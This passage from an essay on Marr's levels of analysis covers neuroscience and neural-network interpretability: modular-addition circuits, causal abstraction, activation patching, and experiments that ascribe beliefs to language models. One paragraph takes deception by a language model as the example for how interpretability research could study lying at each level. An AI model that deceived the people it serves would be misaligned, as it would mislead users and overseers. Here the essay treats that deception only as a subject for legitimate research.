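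So priority worked in this case, but irrelevance fails. Brette's *Rate vs. timing (VII) Marr's levels of analysis* discusses the example as part of a dispute about whether neurons carry information by how often they fire or by exactly when. Theories based on firing rates assume that we can define the brain's algorithms without mentioning individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Suppose a neuron for each ear fires ten times in a tenth of a second. A delay of 0.3 milliseconds will hardly change either count, so an algorithm that uses only those counts can't detect the delay. Jeffress's algorithm is possible only if neurons can keep time to a fraction of a millisecond, and that depends on the hardware.

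### Learning and evolution as levels

In 2012 Poggio added two levels above computation, first learning and then evolution. He thought that a full account of vision must also explain how a child learns to recognize things and how evolution could have produced the learning algorithm. He argued that describing this algorithm and its built-in assumptions might be deeper than describing what the system learns.

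One of Poggio's estimates shows how thinking about learning can change a theory of what vision is for. The same object can appear in about a thousand positions in the visual field and a thousand orientations in depth, and rotating the image or changing its size adds a factor of about ten each, which makes about 10⁸ distinguishable images of one object. By comparison, people can probably distinguish no more than a thousand kinds of dog. A learner who already knew how to discount changes of position, angle and size might need only one example of a face, instead of something like 10⁸. Poggio inferred that learning to discount these changes is the main function of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and predicted that its neurons' responses would reflect how images change as things move.

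Poggio printed comments from two colleagues who doubted that learning and evolution were levels. Keith Nishihara noted that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so all three of Marr's levels apply to it. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm, and could not see how anyone could describe a system completely at the "learning" level. They seem right about the classification. If Marr's levels are questions about a process, they can be asked about learning too. But Poggio's point about explanation still holds, because how a system learned is often part of why it computes one function and not another.

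Poggio also dismissed deep networks as "likely to be just a distraction". He was repeating Marr's complaint of 1975 that a theory of neural networks has little value unless we know what functions they should compute and why. As Pillow notes, algorithms that learn from large datasets have since overtaken the object-recognition methods that Marr and others based on a computational theory. Their success is evidence against Poggio's forecast but not against Marr's complaint, which was about explanation rather than performance. Poggio had noted that learning can let engineers reproduce an ability without understanding the algorithm it uses.

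### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

If the levels constrain one another, researchers with enough data about the lowest one might be able to work out the rest. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a machine that engineers already understand at every level. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and its near-identical version in an Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this map gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

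Jonas and Kording then applied methods that neuroscientists use to study brains. They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. It would resemble Newell's account of a computer, from instructions down through adders and gates to transistors.

An algorithm designed to find cell types sorted the transistors into groups by their connections. Some groups had recognizable jobs, such as storing bits, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. In another test, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. A neuroscientist might conclude from such results that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized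 for that game.

The calculator's four-bit adder shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose one transistor's only job is to carry a 1 into the eights column. Without it, 2 + 3 still gives 5, but 5 + 6 gives 3 instead of 11. A game that never needs that carry would run normally, but a game that needs it would fail. The transistor does the same step of addition in both games.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but did not reveal how the processor handles information, and that more data alone would not help neuroscientists work this out. The chip is easier to study than a human brain because it is deterministic, far smaller, and open to any experiment. But each game uses most of the processor at once, which made the test harder. Jonas and Kording suggested that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.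 Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder would have known to try this.

So the study is evidence that researchers need hypotheses about what a system computes, but not that they should ignore its parts, since the simulation required a complete map of the connections. The results also apply only to the methods that Jonas and Kording used, and another method might do better.

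### Lengyel and Pillow

In September 2019, speakers at a symposium on Marr's legacy debated whether his three levels still help neuroscientists. Máté Lengyel defended the levels and Pillow opposed them, and the *Journal of Physiology* published their arguments in 2024. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel argues that the levels are still valuable nearly forty years after *Vision*. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe his position as pluralist and as building on Marr's original insight.

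Pillow had taught the levels himself and does not want to discard them. One of his complaints is that Marr favoured the computational level and told researchers to start there. Pillow thinks this works for easy problems, such as locating a sound, but not for hard ones, such as recognizing objects. Marr's own zero-crossings and 2½-D sketch were dead ends in computer vision. Researchers who started from data found things that no theory of the task had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

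This is a strong objection to priority as a general rule. However, Jonas and Kording's results suggest that starting from data also has limits, and the discovery of grid cells raised the question of what they compute but did not answer it. An approach that failed in computer vision could also be closer to what the brain does, although Pillow is right that this would need separate evidence.

He also objects that Marr treated the issues at each level as "rather independent of the other two". That view suits digital computers, where a textbook can describe how to sort a list without mentioning a chip. But what a neural network can compute often depends on its architecture and its learning rule. Marr did think that hardware influences the choice of algorithm, so the disagreement is about how strong the influence is, and that strength may differ from one process to another.

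Pillow's remaining complaint is that the levels do not sort research into useful categories. His example is recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another. Neuroscientists often train these networks on a task and compare them with a brain. Some researchers put them at the computational level, but Pillow thinks one could make a case for any of the three levels, and that arguing about it settles nothing. He prefers to distinguish models that describe data from models that derive the best way to achieve some goal.

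Lengyel's side has a reasonable answer if the levels are questions rather than categories, because we can ask all of Marr's questions about one network. But working out what a trained network computes and why may be as hard as it is for a brain. Researchers who train a network to do a task still have to find out what function it has learned. Marr complained about programs whose response to a new case nobody could predict without running them, and Pillow thinks he would have refused to call a recurrent network a computational theory for the same reason.

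## Marr's levels in neural network interpretability

At its lowest level, a trained neural network is a large collection of numbers and a rule for combining them. Each connection between two units has a fixed number called a weight, and each unit has a number called an activation, which changes with the input. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adding the results and applying a simple function to the total. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

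*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example in which two units receive the same two inputs. One has weights 1 and −1, and the other has −1 and 1. Given 5 and 3, their activations are 2 and 0. Given 3 and 5, they are 0 and 2, and given 4 and 4, both are 0. Someone who looked at only one unit would say that it subtracts, but the pair tests for equality, because the two activations match only when the inputs are equal.

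The researchers chose those weights by hand. In most networks, a training program sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones and repeatedly changing all the weights a little to reduce the error. Nobody decides what each unit is for. Newell could learn about a computer's levels from its manuals, but no manual describes a trained network at any level above its weights.

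Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that we understand the chips that run a language model down to their logic gates. We also know the program that multiplies its matrices and the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Yet many of the model's abilities surprise the people who built it, because none of this reveals the procedure the model has learned.

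In a neural network, Marr's lowest level could mean the chips or the weights. Most people who apply his levels here choose the weights and units, since the same network can run on many kinds of chip. McClamrock's view that a system can run one program inside another fits this case well. The matrix program runs on the chip, and the learned procedure runs on the matrix program.

### Sorting the methods by level

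Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal parts interact to produce its behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think interpretability research has mostly concentrated on Marr's implementational level and neglected the computational one. They use deception by a language model to show what each level would add. At the computational level, researchers would define lying for a language model and ask what the behaviour achieves. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementational level, they would look for the layers and units involved. The definition of lying matters at the other two levels because a unit that is active whenever the model produces a falsehood might be tracking lies or honest mistakes.

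Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies locate a part of a model that affects its behaviour but do not explain what the part does. In one GPT model, changing the layers found to carry a fact was not necessarily an effective way to edit that fact. They compare this with research on speech, in which neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved but understood them better only after someone proposed the steps of the computation. They also point out that the implementational level can be studied at several scales, such as single neurons, circuits and whole modules, and that researchers often choose one out of habit.

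Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start at Marr's computational level because the training objective is what we know best. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference. The prediction held when researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when the answer was 29, which people write less often.

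This is a good use of Marr's "why", because the pressures of training explain an odd pattern of errors. But the objective doesn't specify how a network counts, so two networks with the same objective may count differently.

The proposals also differ on where particular methods belong. Ku and colleagues list the geometry of a network's representations under implementation, while He and colleagues put the geometry of activity in groups of neurons under algorithms. Both choices are reasonable because a method can help answer questions at more than one level, so it is safer to classify claims than methods.

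Ku and colleagues place the study of errors and similarity judgements at the algorithmic level, as in psychology. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, reports that Resnik and, separately, Nair and Phillips had used Marr's levels to argue that a model can match people's behaviour without processing sentences as people do. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) extend the three levels to five in order to assess whether AI systems are conscious.

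### Addition on a circle

An algorithmic description of a network is easier to illustrate with a task whose function nobody disputes, such as addition modulo *p*. Addition modulo *p* means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by *p*. On a clock face *p* is 12, so 5 + 7 gives 0. If *p* is 7, 3 + 5 gives 1.

According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the first detailed account came from Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and found that the networks place each number on a circle. The number *a* has the coordinates

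cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*),

where the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle. The network then adds the angles of *a* and *b*, and gives each possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The sum runs over the frequencies the network has learned. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network never has to divide by *p* to find a remainder, because adding *p* to a number only adds whole turns to the angle.

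With *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, neighbouring numbers at frequency 1 are about 51.4 degrees apart. The angles for 3 and 5 are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, which add up to 411.4. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The table gives the scores from frequencies 1 and 2 and their total.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
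| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the margin to 1.6. With all three possible frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli. For *p* = 59, the right answer would score less than 0.006 above its neighbours with frequency 1 alone.

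### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that not all networks add the angles. They named the angle-adding method the clock. It requires multiplication, since cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Nanda and colleagues had attributed the multiplication to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers in which attention weights every input equally, and described a different method, the pizza, in which the network averages the two points.

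For 3 and 5 at frequency 1, the points are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), and their average is (−0.56, −0.27). The average's direction is about 206 degrees, half the sum of the two points' angles (411.4 degrees). The pair 0 and 1 has the same answer, 1, but its average points in the opposite direction, at 26 degrees. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the later parts of the network have to treat the two ends of the line alike. The average also gets closer to the centre as the two original points approach opposite sides of the circle, so the signal from that frequency becomes weak, whereas the clock's signal has the same strength for every pair.

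Zhong and colleagues showed that training settings influence which method a network learns, and that one network can use both. Other researchers disagreed about how many frequencies networks use. Transformers seemed to use three to eight, while theoretical work predicted that simpler networks with one hidden layer would use all of them, about *p*/2. By this point, it seemed that networks might learn several unrelated algorithms for this one task.

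### A description that covers both

McCracken and colleagues reconciled these findings with a more abstract description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the theorem implies that the remainders for those numbers determine any number below the modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number below 91 that fits both results.

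A prime modulus such as 7 has no smaller factors, but a network can do something similar. In the table, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both sets. At frequency 3 the set would be 1, 3 and 6. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. A coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder, and an approximate coset is a set of numbers that are close together when we count round the circle in steps that depend on the frequency. For frequency 2 the step is 4, which gives the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 and puts 4 and 5 next to 1.

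On this account, clocks and pizzas both use a few frequencies to pick out different sets that contain the answer, then choose the number that all the sets contain. McCracken and colleagues compare this with breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can write with different data structures without changing the abstract algorithm.

The researchers trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, under many settings. Most units in the first layer closely followed a cosine wave. In a large share of the networks, the researchers could replace the units' behaviour with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed additional terms that depend on *a* + *b*. They also explained the disagreement about frequencies. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each number uses about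 *p*/2 frequencies, but adding another layer, or letting training adjust the codes, reduces this to a handful. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log *p* is enough for a good margin, and the number the networks used grew at roughly that rate.

Although this description is general enough to cover every network, it still predicts how many frequencies a network will learn and which it will prefer. For a modulus of 66, networks favoured frequencies that divide 66, for which the sets are exact cosets. In Marr's terms, the description is more specific than the function and less specific than the steps, much like Peacocke's level 1.5, and it states what information the network combines. Clock and pizza still differ, because an average, unlike a sum of angles, loses strength for some pairs.

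Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of transformer don't differ even at the lower level. They studied all units that share a frequency as one group, across hundreds of circuits, and found that the groups' activations have equivalent shapes. If so, the earlier researchers saw two algorithms partly because they looked at too fine a grain. McCracken and colleagues concede that the task still isn't fully understood. They can't explain why an extra layer makes networks drop most frequencies, or say how many units each frequency needs.

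### Causal abstraction

A formula can fit a unit's activations even if the unit has no effect on the rest of the network. To show that a network runs an algorithm, researchers must also show that changing the network's states has the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues formalize this requirement as causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one.

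Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. We need a map τ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(*Lᵢ*)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. Here *Lᵢ* is the network after the intervention. So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. In the network from the start of this section, τ would translate two matching activations as "the first two inputs are equal".

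Interchange interventions are especially common. Researchers run the network on one input but set some of its activations to the values they would have for another input. People who study language models often call this activation patching.

Suppose an idealized clock network for *p* = 7 has learned only frequencies 1 and 2. We run it on 3 + 5, for which the answer is 1, but replace the activations for the points at both frequencies with those from a run on 2 + 4, for which the answer is 6. The network then answers 6. This is a weak test, because everything the network passes on at that stage now comes from 2 + 4, so it would answer 6 whatever algorithm it used.

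Copying only the frequency-1 point is more informative. One hypothesis, that this point holds the sum and frequency 2 plays no part, predicts an answer of 6. Another, in the spirit of McCracken and colleagues, is that the network combines partial evidence from both frequencies. The scores for the second hypothesis are as follows.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
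| *k* = 1, from 2 + 4 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 |
| *k* = 2, from 3 + 5 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.78 | −1.12 | −1.80 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

The highest total is for 5, which is the answer to neither sum. (The total is slightly more than the rounded figures suggest.) Frequency 1 now favours 5, 6 and 0, while frequency 2 still favours 1, 4 and 5, so only 5 is in both sets. If a real network gave this answer, it would be good evidence for the second hypothesis, since few other accounts would predict a 5.

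Ku and colleagues list activation patching as an implementational-level method, but in this example it distinguishes between two algorithms. Researchers usually repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### Many explanations for one small network

Interchange interventions can rule out an algorithm, but several others may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations that pass the usual tests. So that they could search exhaustively, they trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is true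 and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

The researchers first ran every possible part of the network as if it were a complete network, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of the units in each circuit, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units whose activations could stand for each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

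As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These numbers combine several kinds of disagreement. Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different units count as incompatible, although in Marr's terms they differ only about its implementation. The 159 placements therefore support at most two algorithms. Two algorithms still leave open which one the network uses, and the circuit search also found many different combinations of gates.

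XOR is also easy to explain in too many ways. It has only four different inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added, and one true-or-false output, so an incorrect account has a good chance of matching by luck. A lucky match is less likely in a modular-addition network, where a swap has *p* possible outcomes and there are *p*² inputs to choose from. The paper supports this diagnosis with a network trained to compute several logic gates at once, for which the number of explanations fell as the researchers added gates, up to about four. But the number of explanations also grew with network size, which suggests that a large model with spare capacity could have the same problem even on a harder task. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

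They say that any explanation that lets us predict and control a network may be good enough, even if it isn't unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But the usual tests are too weak to find the algorithm that the network really uses, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those in the parts it would otherwise leave out, or combining several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues recommend.

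The comparison with physics works only for explanations that make the same predictions in every case we care about. Two accounts of a network may predict the same results for all the swaps researchers have tried and still differ on an input nobody has tried, which is often the kind of case we most want an explanation to cover.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The other objection concerns the map between the network and the algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' equality example, the network must decide whether the statement "the first two inputs are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two inputs are equal". One machine could store the truth values of both statements and then compare them, while another could store the first truth value and the final answer. A simple one-to-one map turns the second machine's states into the first's, because the first truth value and the final answer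 together determine the second truth value. Whether the second machine counts as storing the second truth value therefore depends on whether we allow this map.

In a trained network, one piece of information is often spread over many units, so researchers usually look for it with a flexible map instead of assigning units to variables by hand. The map transforms a layer's activations into new variables, some of which represent a variable of the algorithm. After researchers swap the values of those variables, the map's inverse turns the new variables back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes used to measure the activations.

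Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs it, as long as five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. Texts meet this condition.
- Different inputs always produce different states in each layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
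- In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from that state whatever any algorithm would have computed from the input. When a researcher replaces the value of one of the algorithm's variables, the map can compute a layer state that makes the network produce the algorithm's new answer. The map therefore does the algorithm's calculation, with the network supplying only the input and output.

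The idealized clock fails the second condition because it puts 3 + 5 and 0 + 1 at the same point. No map could recover the original numbers from that point, so the theorem wouldn't apply. A real network usually keeps traces of the two numbers alongside the sum, and an unrestricted map can use these traces even if the rest of the network doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models with between 31 and 410 million weights on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. Only the larger models had learned the task, but with a complicated map the algorithm could be aligned with all of them. It fitted perfectly even before training, when the weights were random. On the equality task, a small untrained network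 reached more than 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest language model was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

The theorem makes an older worry precise. Geiger and colleagues recall that philosophers once proposed that a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states onto the states of the computation. Critics replied that almost any object would then implement almost any computation. Newell's argument that an amplifier has no logic level had the same weakness. Interchange interventions seemed to avoid the problem because they test causes instead of just matching states, but the theorem shows that they avoid it only if something limits the map.

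Sutter and colleagues note that their proof has limits too. It shows that a perfect map exists, but they describe that map as an extreme form of overfitting that needs complete information about the network. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that it would work for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the choice of maps. That is a good standard, but it doesn't explain away the experimental results, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had kept out of the map's training. A harder test would be a different kind of swap, where a map that works on new examples of the same kind could still fail.

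Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the proof, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear map might miss a variable that the network uses. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, and that more flexible maps increase this risk. With one such map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail.

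A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, it is responsible for the result. Sutter and colleagues' data suggest that the comparison is informative, because simpler maps became more accurate as training went on. A swap in the modular-addition network is more convincing if the researchers choose the circle and its frequency before they test it, because the map then cannot be adjusted to fit the prediction that 3 + 5 will become 5. Passing this test would still not settle whether the network's point on the circle is about a number.

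## Ascribing content to trained networks

Replacing one point on the modular-addition circle with another changes the network's answer as changing the sum would, but we still need a reason to say that the point stands for a number. The same problem arises when people say that a language model "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is or "represents" a passage as Spanish.

David Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that theories of what gives a mental state its content mostly rely on information, use or both. On an information theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On a use theory, a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use handles these better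 but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has.

Researchers decode a network's activations to find out what information they contain. To find out whether the network uses that information, they change the activations and watch what the network does. They can also ignore the activations, as Newell's observer would, and ask whether ascribing a belief predicts the network's behaviour across many tasks.

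### Decoding information that nothing uses

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one thing from a network's activations. To make a probe for cats, they record activations while the network processes pictures with and without cats, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If it works on new pictures, the activations carry information about cats. But the network may never use that information. In Newell's terms, it may lack the access that the probe has.

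In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, published experiments that separate decoding from use. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a direction in the space of activations. To find these directions, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations at one layer affect what the model outputs then and later, and averaged the effects over a thousand ordinary texts. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all the tokens are

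scores = *W J h*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the text, *J* contains the average effects on the last layer, and *W* is the model's own table for turning its last layer into scores. A high score for "Spanish" means that activations like these tend to make the model say "Spanish", either immediately or later on.

The researchers can also swap two words in the activations. If an activation had only three components, 5 for "Spanish", 1 for "French" and 2 for everything else, the swap would turn (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2). Real directions overlap, which makes the calculation harder, but the swap still leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged.

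In one experiment, the model read a passage whose language was obvious but never named, then did one of several tasks. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the question.

| Task | Ordinary answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
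| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. Over eight passages, the answers to questions about the language followed the swap on almost every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed. Yet the lens found the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. Someone who only decoded the activations would have concluded that the model was using the same representation in all of them.

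The state that the lens finds meets Pylyshyn's requirement of a physical code that helps to produce the behaviour when the model names an author, but not when it continues the passage. Something else in the network must keep the continuation in Spanish. The swapped model is also awkward for Newell, because no single body of knowledge predicts that it will both call the passage French and continue it in Spanish. He could reply that the researchers had disrupted the model at a lower level, and that any higher level can fail when that happens.

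Another experiment separates knowledge from access in an unaltered model. The model had to continue eleven passages with lines of a regular width, state how long the lines were, or give the first letter of that number.

When the model continued one of the passages, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping any numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When asked for the line length, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, and the swap changed this to S. At the knowledge level, the model knows the line length in every case. Its representation of that length seems to be available for reporting or further reasoning only when the task calls for it.

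### Changing what a state says

The strongest evidence that a state has a certain content comes from changing the state and getting the behaviour expected from the new content. The Anthropic researchers gave the model sentences such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Finishing this one requires working out that the animal is a spider. Using the lens, the researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

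They repeated the test with 50 such questions, each time choosing another item of the same kind at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new item in 54 per cent of trials, and the larger models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 per cent.

Swapping the direction for "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which worked only in later layers. This suggests that the network first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs, rather than that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer 8 and the swap changes the answer directly. The lens also avoids the main problem with flexible maps. It is linear, and the researchers computed it from ordinary texts, so they could not adjust it to make a particular swap succeed.

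A related experiment shows that a probe can pick up a lot that the network hardly uses. The researchers made a probe for each unspoken item by averaging the activations from several questions that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the items. They split each probe into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance.

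Swapping this small part produced the expected answer on 61 per cent of trials, over 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent with the lens part held fixed. So most of what the probe detected was related to the item but contributed little to the answer.

These results depend on which wrong answer the model gives, as well as on the answer changing. Answering 6 for a spider is the error we would expect from a system that had mistaken the spider for an ant. Random damage would not usually produce this kind of error.

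### One change, many tasks

A belief normally affects more than one action. To test for something similar in a model, researchers swapped "France" for "China" in several unfinished sentences about France's capital, main language and continent. The same swap made the model complete each sentence as if it were about China.

They then ran 192 swaps on countries, months, animals and number words, using sixteen kinds of question. The expected answer came first in 76 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. A swap was more likely to fail if the original word was only weakly present in the lens. That could mean that the model handles small numbers in some other way, or that the lens has the wrong directions for them.

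Pylyshyn has a good argument for ascribing content where the swaps succeed. We can describe a swap at the level of activations, but to state what the new answers have in common, we need to say that they are true of China.

A defender of Stich's syntactic theory could answer that they are simply words that often appear near "China" in the training data. Chalmers considers it tricky to say whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world. Another swap gives some evidence against the purely verbal account. The model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", in Chinese. The lens found the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". So the state was not tied to one English word, though it could still be about words in a more abstract sense.

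Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advised visitors to the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But Chalmers notes that such an edit may not work in reverse, since a model prompted with "Rome has a tower called" still doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would usually make the connection in both directions.

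Purely behavioural tests have the same difficulty. In a story that psychologists use to study how people understand false beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A reader should expect this person to think the bag contains chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman (2023) changed such stories so that, for example, the bag was transparent. The older model GPT-3.5 passed the original tests but often still ascribed a false belief to someone who could see the popcorn. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared if the story spelled out what follows from the bag being transparent.

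Newell could say that the model had the relevant knowledge but could not access it. But if we can explain every failure this way, ascribing knowledge to the model predicts nothing. We also need to predict when the model will have access, and knowing how it was trained helps us do that. For example, "Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. If we knew only that GPT-4 knew the cipher, we would expect the same accuracy on both.

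### Standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that an internal state of a large language model (LLM) should meet if we want to treat it as a belief. Each standard is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: on subjects where we expect the model to do well, the state should mostly mark true claims as true.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together logically, and rephrasing a claim shouldn't change them.
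- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for claims about cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

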